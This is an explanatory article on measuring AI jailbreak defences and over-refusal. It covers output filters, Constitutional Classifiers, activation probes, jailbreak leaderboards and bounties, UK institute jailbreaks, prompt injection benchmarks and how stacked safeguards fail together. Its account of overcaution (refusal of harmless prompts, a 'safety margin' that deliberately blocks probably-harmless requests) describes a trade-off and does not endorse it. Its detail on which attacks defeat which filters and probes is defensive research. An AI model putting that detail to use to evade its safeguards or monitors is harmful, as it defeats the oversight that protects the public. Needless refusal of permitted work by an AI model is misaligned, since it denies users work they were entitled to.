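In Kim and colleagues' Purple Problem of 2024, the only forbidden output was the word "purple", so there was no dispute about what counted as forbidden. Models trained to avoid the word still produced it when given text that an algorithm had optimised against them. The researchers then added examples of such text to the training. The retrained models avoided the word every time on new examples of the same kind, but in at most 8.7% of cases when the researchers ran the algorithm again on the retrained models.

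The retraining did make the attack require more computation. For one model, the algorithm needed about 100 steps before any defensive training, 500 after the first round and 2,300 after the second. The researchers also gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, which users of a commercial service don't have. The models were small, with about seven billion parameters each, so the percentages describe early defences, not current products.

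Even this simple rule reduced usefulness. When asked what colour red and blue make, one trained model replied that equal amounts give a colour "intermediate between the two". The correct answer to this harmless question was "purple", the word the rule forbade.

A program that checks each answer for the word "purple" would solve the Purple Problem. Kim and colleagues found that similar output filters nearly solved several public safety tests, because those tests defined harm so simply. No such check exists for real weapons information. An output filter for that has to judge meaning, so people can still dispute what counts as harmful, and the scores of harmful and harmless answers still overlap.

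### How much refusal a strong filter needed in 2025

With Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic tried to build such a filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers are based on a written list of topics, which Anthropic calls a constitution. It permits a recipe for mustard, for example, but not one for mustard gas. The researchers expanded the machine-written training examples with translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak styles, and added ordinary harmless requests. The permitted topics help the classifier learn to tell a question about household chemicals from one about nerve agents.

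The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None found one, although nine of the 113 reports contained sufficiently detailed answers to more than six of the ten questions. However, the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. The result shows that a very strict filter is hard to break, but almost nobody would pay for a service that strict.

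For the next version, the researchers first set limits on false positives. For example, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on a public collection of multi-turn chatbot conversations. The researchers then tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. They also greatly expanded the list of permitted topics.

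They tested this version on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's February 2025 announcement, the model complied with 86% of the prompts with only its refusal training and 4.4% with the classifiers added. The classifiers increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 real conversations.

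That increase amounts to about 19 conversations, too few to rule out chance, so the true increase could be noticeably smaller or larger. It is also an average over people who mostly weren't asking about chemistry, and Sharma and colleagues report a more noticeable increase for chemistry questions. The figure covers only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader list of weapons topics, the false-positive rate was about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic, which would mean 174,000 refusals a day on a service with 10 million daily conversations.

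In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on this and held more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and another had used a borderline one.

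The public test was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a live service it could have investigated persistent users and patched the weakness. Still, the classifiers held for five days and failed on the sixth, when the only change was that the attackers had put in more effort.

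### Fewer refusals from a better classifier

Cunningham and colleagues built the successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, in January 2026. Its first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes text. The model computes those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

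The team compared four systems. It counted high-risk vulnerabilities, its term for techniques that unlock more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
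| Two-stage version without a probe | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Reading the request and answer together roughly halved both the vulnerability rate and the refusals, but used more compute. Reducing both at once requires a better classifier, since changing the threshold alone can't do it. The final system reduced vulnerabilities further and used less compute, but refused slightly more traffic than the two systems before it.

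Anthropic's public announcement, *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, gives the earlier system's refusal increase as 0.38%, which makes the improvement look larger than it does in the table. The table uses a later implementation of the older design, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%. Much of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% therefore happened before the changes that the 2026 paper describes.

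The 0.05% is the share of real traffic that the system flagged during a month in which it scored requests without blocking any. That share includes any requests that deserved a refusal, so false positives were at most 0.05% of the traffic. At 10 million requests a day, the system would flag 5,000. This average again covers users with different rates, because in the team's tests the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

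Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. A single discovery is weak evidence of how often attackers would find such vulnerabilities. If the final system were as vulnerable as the older design, and discoveries were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of attackers finding one or none in that many attempts. The paper also reports that experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without a probe, using automated tools and substantial effort.

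### How Google weighed the two errors

Kramár and colleagues at Google built probes that read the internal numbers of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. To balance false positives against missed attacks, they set each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of its error rates. The weights were 50 for false positives on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions.

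These weights count a percentage point of false positives ten times as heavily as a percentage point of misses, but there are far more ordinary requests than attacks. On the invented service with 10 million requests a day, one percentage point of false positives is about 100,000 requests, while one percentage point of misses is ten attacks. Each missed attack therefore counts as much as about 1,000 wrongly flagged ordinary requests. Because security questions have a low weight, people who work in security bear more of the errors than other users, which the researchers regard as acceptable.

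They report results for two probes, the one they selected for further study and a much more sensitive one, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, instructed to act as a classifier.

| Test requests | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | More sensitive probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.88% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% | 17.45% |
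| Very long harmless requests wrongly flagged | 1.23% | 0.7% | 43.97% |
| Plain attack requests missed | 8.58% | 8.58% | 8.35% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 42.46% | 20.65% | 3.94% |

The more sensitive probe catches almost all the disguised attacks, but it also flags 44% of very long harmless requests. It scores a text on its most suspicious points, and a longer text has more points that could look suspicious. The researchers had set the thresholds on short requests, so the test also shows that a threshold that works on one kind of request can fail on another.

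The selected probe's error rates vary just as widely with the kind of request. It wrongly flags harmless security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary coding requests, and it misses disguised attacks about five times as often as plain ones. All these figures come from test sets that the researchers deliberately made different from the training data. They do not measure how often probes fail in Gemini, although the work informed the probes that Google has since deployed in it.

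Running the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as running the language-model classifiers. When the probe passed uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either alone and cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash on everything. However, the margins of error were wide, and most of the combinations tested were too close to rank with confidence.

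Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their probes examine only requests, so they cannot catch a harmful answer while the model is writing it. They also say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests to Fable 5 that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests a "safety margin". The classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as one to find vulnerabilities. They also block requests that have only a small chance of being harmful, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic says it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

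To see how the margin helps against a jailbreak, suppose harmful requests score 0.7 or more, ambiguous ones score between 0.5 and 0.7, and the developer sets the threshold at 0.3. The margin is the band from 0.3 to 0.5. A disguise that lowers every score by 0.1 lets through only requests that originally scored between 0.3 and 0.4, which were probably harmless. An attacker needs a disguise that lowers the score by at least 0.4 to get a harmful request through. If the threshold were 0.5, with no margin, lowering the score by 0.2 would be enough.

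The margin therefore delays attackers who use weak disguises. It gives little protection against a technique that makes any request look innocent, because such a technique can lower a score of 0.9 to below any threshold a usable service could set. Anthropic said on 30 June 2026 that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

Some reported jailbreaks only get answers to requests inside the margin. The defence has then failed to block a request it was meant to block, but the answer may be of no use to an attacker. Anthropic says the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported up to that date were of this minor kind. The claim is plausible for the technique that led Anthropic to add a new classifier, since several less capable models could find the same software flaws. But Anthropic set the boundaries of the margin itself, and outsiders can check its judgement only by examining what each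 jailbreak produced.

The margin also blocks some harmless requests. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a less capable model, so each false positive harms the user less and a lower threshold is easier to justify. A programmer whose task needs the stronger model is still worse off. Anthropic's notice gives no false-positive rate for the margin or the new classifier, so readers cannot tell how many harmless requests the safeguards block for each harmful one they stop.

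### Both errors on one scoreboard

A developer can make either error look small by reporting it without the other. *FORTRESS* (2025), a test from Scale AI, measures both how often a model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Experts wrote 500 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers about weapons, political violence and crime, and each is paired with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. For example, the harmful prompt might be a request for a plan to repeat a crime, and the harmless one a request for a historical account of that crime.

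For each harmful prompt, three language models answer four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the reply contains usable harmful information. The risk score is the average percentage of "yes" verdicts, decided by majority. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless partners that the model refuses. Lower is better for both. These are some of the paired scores on the leaderboard of Scale AI's *Fortress*, which adds private prompts to the public set:

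| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| OpenAI o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 18.06 | 5.24 |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 24.76 | 1.89 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 13.16 |
| GPT-4o | 47.18 | 1.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 version | 61.68 | 1.58 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

The models at the ends of the table show the trade-off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest risk score and refuses a fifth of the harmless prompts, while DeepSeek R1 has the highest risk score and refuses almost none. But Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses more harmless prompts than o3 and still has a higher risk score. Claude Opus 4 refuses about as few harmless prompts as GPT-4o, with roughly half the risk score. These differences depend on how well each model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, as well as how cautious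 its developer chose to make it.

Neither score measures how often harmful replies or needless refusals occur in everyday use. A risk score of 13 does not mean that 13% of the harmful prompts succeeded, because a reply can receive partial credit. The over-refusal score comes from harmless prompts chosen because they resemble harmful ones, so the refusal rate on ordinary requests could be very low even with a score of 21.

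All the models in the table date from mid-2025 or earlier. Newer entries have brought the lowest risk score on the leaderboard down to 8.24. Among them, Meta's Muse Spark scores 20.22, and Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning scores 20.52. Scale AI lists no over-refusal scores for these newer entries, so readers can't tell from the leaderboard whether the models have become better at recognising harm or just refuse more.

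## What tests of current models found, and what a result of zero means

Some tests of current models record no failures. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested four leading models with 1,500 attacks each and found no universal jailbreak for two of them, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A result like this does not show that the true success rate is zero, but it limits how high the rate could be.

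Suppose a fraction p of all attacks of some kind would succeed, and testers draw n of them at random. The chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

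p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 failed attacks, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.3%. If the true rate were higher than that, more than 95% of such tests would have recorded at least one success. The true rate could be 0.3%, a hundredth of that, or zero, so the limit is not an estimate of it. If a service receives 10,000 attacks of the same kind a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean about 30 successes.

Testers need 30,000 attempts without a harmful response to bring the limit down to 0.01%, and three million to bring it down to one in a million. The limit stays above zero no matter how many attempts fail.

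### When the limit applies

The formula assumes that testers draw their attacks independently from the population of attacks they want to make a claim about. A thousand rewordings of ten ideas are closer to ten attempts than to a thousand. After ten clean attempts, the exact formula gives a limit of about 26%.

The system must also stay the same for the result to apply. If the developer later retrains the model or changes a threshold, the new system may be better or worse than the one the testers measured.

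Finally, the grader may miss some harmful answers. If it catches only a share h of them, the recorded success rate is hp, and the limit rises to 3/(hn). If it misses half, 1,000 attempts with no recorded success give a limit of 0.6%.

None of these conditions hold for an attacker who adapts to the defence. The attacker uses each refusal to choose the next attempt, so the attempts are not random draws from a fixed population. The attack may come months after the test, when the safeguards have changed. The attacker also judges whether an answer is useful, and may disagree with the testers' grader.

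Researchers distinguish static attacks from adaptive ones. In a static attack, the tester fixes every message in advance, including any follow-up. In an adaptive attack, a person or program uses the system's responses to search for a prompt that works.

Success rates can differ greatly between types of attack. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues) measured a success rate of 0% for known attacks on a set of filters and 71% for an attack that adapted to them. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Nicola Franco, 2026) recorded success rates under fixed disguises of 0.04% for Fable 5 and 0.17% for Claude Opus 4.8. When another language model composed the attacks, the rates were 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for the newer Fable 5.1.

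### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard on 29 July 2026. Besides Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it covers Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues tested all four through the companies' interfaces for software developers, so the results reflect both the models' own refusals and any filters the companies apply there.

The researchers collected 67 components of jailbreaks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program made 1,000 attacks by combining components at random, and one experienced tester designed another 500. All 1,500 attacks were static, meaning that they did not adapt to the model's responses.

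The tests used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half state a harmful aim. The rest mention no aim but ask for technical details so specific that they have little innocent use. Two outside experts reviewed each of these technical requests. They agreed less often on the chemical and explosives requests, where dangerous procedures overlap with industrial ones.

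Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. It kept those that worked on at least four, screened them again on 24 new requests, and ran only the survivors on all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one by random search |
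|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

Many of the 448 successes against Grok 4.5 combine the same components in slightly different ways, so they represent fewer than 448 separate weaknesses. Even so, the gap between the two pairs of models is far too wide to be due to chance.

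The team also tested three older models. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. It found ten for Grok 4.3 in biology, all from the expert attacks. Grok 4.3's successor had none in biology but at least as many as Grok 4.3 in every other domain. A new version can therefore fix one weakness without becoming safer overall.

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the tested kinds reliably produces usable help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. FAR.AI chose this threshold because several developers already use publicly described defences that can meet it. A model that fails is therefore open to attacks that competitors have learned to stop. Passing is much less informative than failing, because the standard does not cover adaptive attacks.

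### How much the two zeros prove

The 3/n limit applies only to the random attacks. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 1,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak mean that fewer than about 0.3% of attacks drawn in the same way would be universal jailbreaks. If all 100 million combinations were equally likely to be drawn, up to 300,000 of them could still work.

Adding the expert's 500 attacks to the 1,000 random ones would not justify lowering this limit to 0.2%. The expert chose attacks that were likely to succeed, so they are not a random sample. On the weaker models, they succeeded far more often than the random attacks did. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%.

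The expert attacks are still useful evidence. A skilled person chose components that often worked on other models, and none of the combinations reached the cut-off on these two. That makes it less likely that an attacker could break these models by recombining public techniques, although no formula gives the probability.

A zero in this table also doesn't mean that the model gave no harmful answers. An attack that unlocked 40% of the requests in every domain would not count, because the cut-off is 75%. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model Safeguards* (2026), said that the two models "did not fail once", but the count supports only the narrower claim that no attack worked reliably across a domain.

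The automatic grader misses some harmful answers, which makes the cut-off for calling an attack universal stricter than it looks. Members of the team labelled 600 answers by hand and found that the grader had counted 2.3% of the safe answers as harmful and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would be recorded as working on about 69%, too few to count as universal. In biology, the grader missed a third of the harmful answers, so even an attack that worked every time would have had an average recorded rate of only 67%.

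The misses cannot have been spread that evenly, because the grader recorded ten biological jailbreaks of Grok 4.3. The zeros in biology are still weaker evidence than the zeros in cyber, where the grader missed only 11%.

The grader probably did not miss widespread failures in the Claude and GPT models. The team checked 100 randomly chosen answers from each of two predecessors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The first person to label them marked five of the GPT-5.5 answers as harmful, but reviewers who rechecked those five without knowing the earlier verdicts judged them all safe. With no harmful answers among 100, the upper limit on the share of harmful answers is about 3% for each model. Nobody made the same check on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

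### What the cost figures mean

Timm and colleagues calculated the average costs of $58 and $278 by dividing what they spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For the two stronger models, the search found none, so they used the reasoning behind the 3/n limit and divided by about three instead of zero. The resulting figure of $14,200 is a lower bound that depends on the size of the test. A longer search that also found nothing would raise it, even if the models stayed the same.

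The amounts also depend on how the attacker works. For cyber requests on Grok 4.5, the simple average is $24. Timm and colleagues also estimated that an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, but wants to be sure it is reliable, would spend $206 by screening candidates cheaply first, or $954 by testing every candidate in full. The order of the models stayed the same under every set of assumptions the team tried, so the ranking is more dependable than the prices.

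FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as drawing harmful information from every domain. That goes further than the paper, whose definition requires success in only one domain. No attack on Grok 4.5 was universal in biology. The announcement is more careful about the two strong models, calling their result "not a certificate of safety".

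These prices are all for an attacker who has FAR.AI's software and searches at random. Developers search much harder. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, a chip used to run AI models, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed price of one dollar an hour, that would cost more than $700,000, about 50 times the $14,200.

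Five days after the launch, Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that frontier developers' safeguards "are not robust", because researchers consistently find ways round them. They added that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it.

### The UK institute's jailbreaks

Experts at the UK government's AI Security Institute adapt their attacks to each system they test. Xander Davies, a researcher there, described the results in a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*. He defined a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user carry out a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model. The institute had broken every system it tested, but for some models the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Measured by time, defences had improved greatly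 even though the success rate was still 100%.

In 2026 the institute tested GPT-5.5, for which FAR.AI later reported no universal jailbreak. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a technique that drew forbidden content on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. The technique also worked when the model acted as an agent over many steps. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the institute was testing the safeguards meant for public use.

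The experts needed six hours, according to another news report, *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the fix worked.

Tests of GPT-5.6 had a similar result. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, by the security company Penligent, summarises the relevant part of OpenAI's system card. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours. They worked during long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them. The jailbreaks also did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public tests of hacking skill. OpenAI says it reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them.

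Both sets of findings can be true because the two groups tested the same models in different ways. FAR.AI sent prepared messages and recorded which worked. The institute's experts could study a refusal, change their approach and try again for hours. An expert may need to find only one weakness that no combination of the 67 components exploits.

The tasks differed too. FAR.AI scored written replies in a chat and did not let the models use tools, while the institute's jailbreaks also worked in long tasks where the model acted for the user. A safeguard that holds in a chat could fail in these longer tasks.

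Timing may explain part of the difference for GPT-5.6. The system card came out on 9 July, after the institute's pre-launch rounds, and FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July. By then OpenAI had probably acted on the institute's reports. FAR.AI's clean result is therefore consistent with the earlier jailbreaks, which may no longer have worked.

One success is enough to show that a universal jailbreak exists, however many other attempts fail, so the institute's findings settle the question for the versions it attacked. FAR.AI's result is better evidence about less skilled attackers who try public techniques and give up. The $14,200 figure is a poor guide to a skilled attacker's costs, because six hours of expert work may well cost less, not counting the years it takes to become an expert.

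OpenAI also ran its own jailbreak test on GPT-5.6, using attacks that adapted over the course of a conversation. It first removed most of the safeguards to measure how well the model alone resists. GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5. The result is weak evidence about the complete service, where separate classifiers also monitor the conversation, and OpenAI treats it as a rough indication.

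### The resilience gap

MLCommons published version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. Its main measure is the resilience gap, which compares the same model with and without an attack:

Resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers to the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks

The gap was 7.57 percentage points for the eight open-weight models together. Maple and colleagues report a mean gap of about 21 points for the three smallest models, which have up to 31 billion parameters. If all eight models count equally, the other five averaged about zero, so the overall gap comes almost entirely from the three smallest. Maple and colleagues caution that so few models cannot establish a link between the gap and model size.

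A model with a small gap can still be unsafe, so readers need the starting rate as well as the gap. If attacks raise one model's unsafe answers from 1% to 6%, its gap is 5 points. A second model that goes from 30% to 32% has a gap of only 2 points, although it gives far more unsafe answers both with and without attacks.

A developer could also shrink the gap, or make it negative, by training a model to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests. Maple and colleagues therefore recommend reading the scores alongside a measure of how capable the system is.

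The comparison largely cancels the errors from safe answers graded as harmful, provided the grader mislabels the same share of them in both conditions. If a grader catches 90% of harmful answers and mislabels 2% of safe ones, the measured gap is 88% of the true gap, whatever the starting rate. But a grader's error rates may change when an attack alters the form of the answer. Maple and colleagues left one of their twelve attacks out of the results because the grader could not handle it.

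Every attack used a known technique and was sent as a single text message. The benchmark therefore measures how well models resist familiar, static attacks. It does not test them against an expert who keeps trying, or with a company's filters in place.

### Gray Swan's figures for the newest models

More recent models appear in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company opened to the public in December 2026. Two of its benchmarks measure how often jailbreaks get help with chemical and biological weapons. The attacks include single messages and longer conversations, and Gray Swan keeps the test requests private so that developers cannot train on them. These are the chances of success within one attempt for three models from November 2026:

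| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These models are not necessarily weaker than the two that passed FAR.AI's test, even though none of their rates is zero. A model could fail on 1.4% of attempts here and still score zero on FAR.AI's leaderboard if many different techniques each worked occasionally.

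An attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed than the table suggests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, reports that the safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

Gray Swan also pays members of the public to attack models in competitions, without telling them which model they are attacking. In the competition that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

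Only 1,179 of the participants, about 26%, succeeded at least once. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages on average. If everyone had sent that many, and each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, almost everyone would have succeeded at least once. Many people probably sent only a few messages, while skilled attackers succeeded repeatedly. The 2.8% average is therefore a poor estimate of how often either a beginner or an expert succeeds. It also counts every message as an attempt, so ten messages sent to prepare for a successful one count as ten failures and lower the rate.

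The competitions collect prompt injections as well as jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that the model reads for the user, such as a web page, and the user is the victim. Gray Swan has a separate benchmark for prompt injections, on which attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. These figures measure how safely an agent handles untrusted text, not how readily the model would help its own user make a weapon.

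### Why the figures do not fit on one scale

None of these tests measures how often harmful answers occur in ordinary use. OpenAI tried to forecast that rate for GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model write its own last reply to each, and used an automatic grader to check those replies for forbidden content. It estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy, before any separate filter acted on them.

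That rate is tiny, but it is a share of all replies, and most replies answer harmless requests. If one request in a thousand asked for harassing content and all the violations came from those requests, the model would fail on 8.6% of them. If the share were one in a hundred, it would fail on 0.86%. Without knowing how many requests are harmful, nobody can convert OpenAI's forecast into a residual failure rate or compare it with the results of a jailbreak test.

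The other figures differ just as much in what they count.

| Test | What counts as a success | Who or what attacks | What faces the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | A technique that works on at least 75% of a domain's requests | Prepared messages | Commercial services |
| UK institute on GPT-5.5, reported by Digital Watch | A technique that works on all the cyber queries supplied | Experts who adapt | Safeguards meant for public use |
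| Maple and colleagues | One unsafe answer | Prepared single messages | Open-weight models |
| Gray Swan, weapons benchmarks | One success within one attempt | Single messages and longer conversations | 54 models |
| OpenAI, forecast | One reply that breaks a policy | Nobody in particular | The model without separate filters |

Converting the numbers to a common unit would not help, because changing the attacks can change how the models rank. *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco study (Conley and Chang, 2026), tested the same commercial models with single messages and with longer conversations, and the two methods ranked them differently. Results for GPT-5.5 differed even more, with FAR.AI finding no universal jailbreak and the model's defences failing on all of the UK institute's cyber queries.

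The tests consistently show that models differ widely even under identical attacks, so the choice of model matters to anyone who deploys one. They also show that wherever attackers could adapt, they got some harmful answers, even from the models that best resisted prepared messages. A buyer comparing two models should use results from the same test, run at about the same time with the same safeguards switched on, and prefer a test whose attackers resemble those the product will face.

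## What several layers of defence add, and where they fail together

After choosing a model, a deployer can add its own checks, and the standard advice is not to rely on any single one. Security engineers call this defence in depth, where one safeguard may catch what another misses. Against cyber misuse, for example, OpenAI combines refusal training and safety classifiers with later detection and disruption of attackers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that everyone recommends layers but nobody says how much protection each one adds. That depends on how often a new layer fails on the same requests as the existing ones.

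### The chance that two layers both miss

For two filters, A and B, that examine the same request:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Suppose two filters, A and B, each miss 5% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, B misses 5% of what A missed, and together they miss 5% × 5% = 0.25%. If B instead misses 60% of what A missed, together they miss 5% × 60% = 3%. B is still useful, because it stops 40% of the harmful requests that A lets through, but a developer who multiplied the two miss rates would underestimate the combined miss rate by a factor of 12. In the extreme case, layers that all fail under the same conditions protect no better than one, as Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*.

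Researchers often express the overlap as a correlation, φ, which is 0 when misses are independent and 1 when two filters always miss together. If the miss rates are a and b, the formula becomes:

P(both miss) = ab + φ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

In the example, a φ of about 0.58 produces the 3%.

Two filters can have correlated misses even if they have nothing in common. Suppose 10% of harmful requests are well disguised, and each filter misses half of those and catches all the rest. Each filter then misses 5% of harmful requests overall. Even if the filters miss disguised requests independently of each other, 10% × 50% × 50% = 2.5% of harmful requests get past both, ten times the 0.25% found by multiplying 5% by 5%. The misses are correlated only because some requests are harder to catch than others.

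### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured this overlap for seven safeguards. They tested the safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open model that is easy to jailbreak, because a defence that almost never fails leaves too few failures to compare.

The researchers used 100 harmful requests and four kinds of attack. The first sent the requests unchanged, and the second added the same fixed text to each. The other two were adaptive. One was a genetic search, which repeatedly varies prompts and keeps the most promising. The other used a language model that read the replies and rewrote its own prompts. Each attack success rate below comes from 300 attempts.

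| Safeguard | How it works | Plain request | Fixed text added | Genetic search | Rewriting by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 7% | 32% | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | A separate classifier checks requests and answers | 0% | 0% | 3% | 19% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Answers several slightly altered copies of the request and follows the majority | 3% | 5% | 65% | 19% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 7% | 0% | 72% | 24% |
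| Middle-layer probe | Reads the model's internal numbers halfway through | 3% | 29% | 73% | 21% |
| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks text with unusual surface features | 7% | 32% | 74% | 24% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads the model's internal numbers near the start | 3% | 32% | 75% | 21% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Standing instructions that encourage refusal | 3% | 13% | 75% | 7% |

Without a defence, the genetic search succeeded 74% of the time, with a 95% interval of 69% to 79%. Five of the seven safeguards left the rate inside that interval. The perturbation aggregator lowered it to 65%, a small but statistically clear improvement, and the guard model lowered it to 3%.

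The guard model did much worse against prompts rewritten by a language model than against the genetic search. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that 81% of the rewriting attempts failed against the guard model, but 78% failed with no defence. The rewriting attack tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts as the genetic search, so a larger number of attempts can't explain its success. The refusal-priming prompt cut this attack's success rate from 22% to 7%, although it had made no difference to the genetic search. A developer who had tested only the genetic search would have discarded the safeguard that worked best against rewriting.

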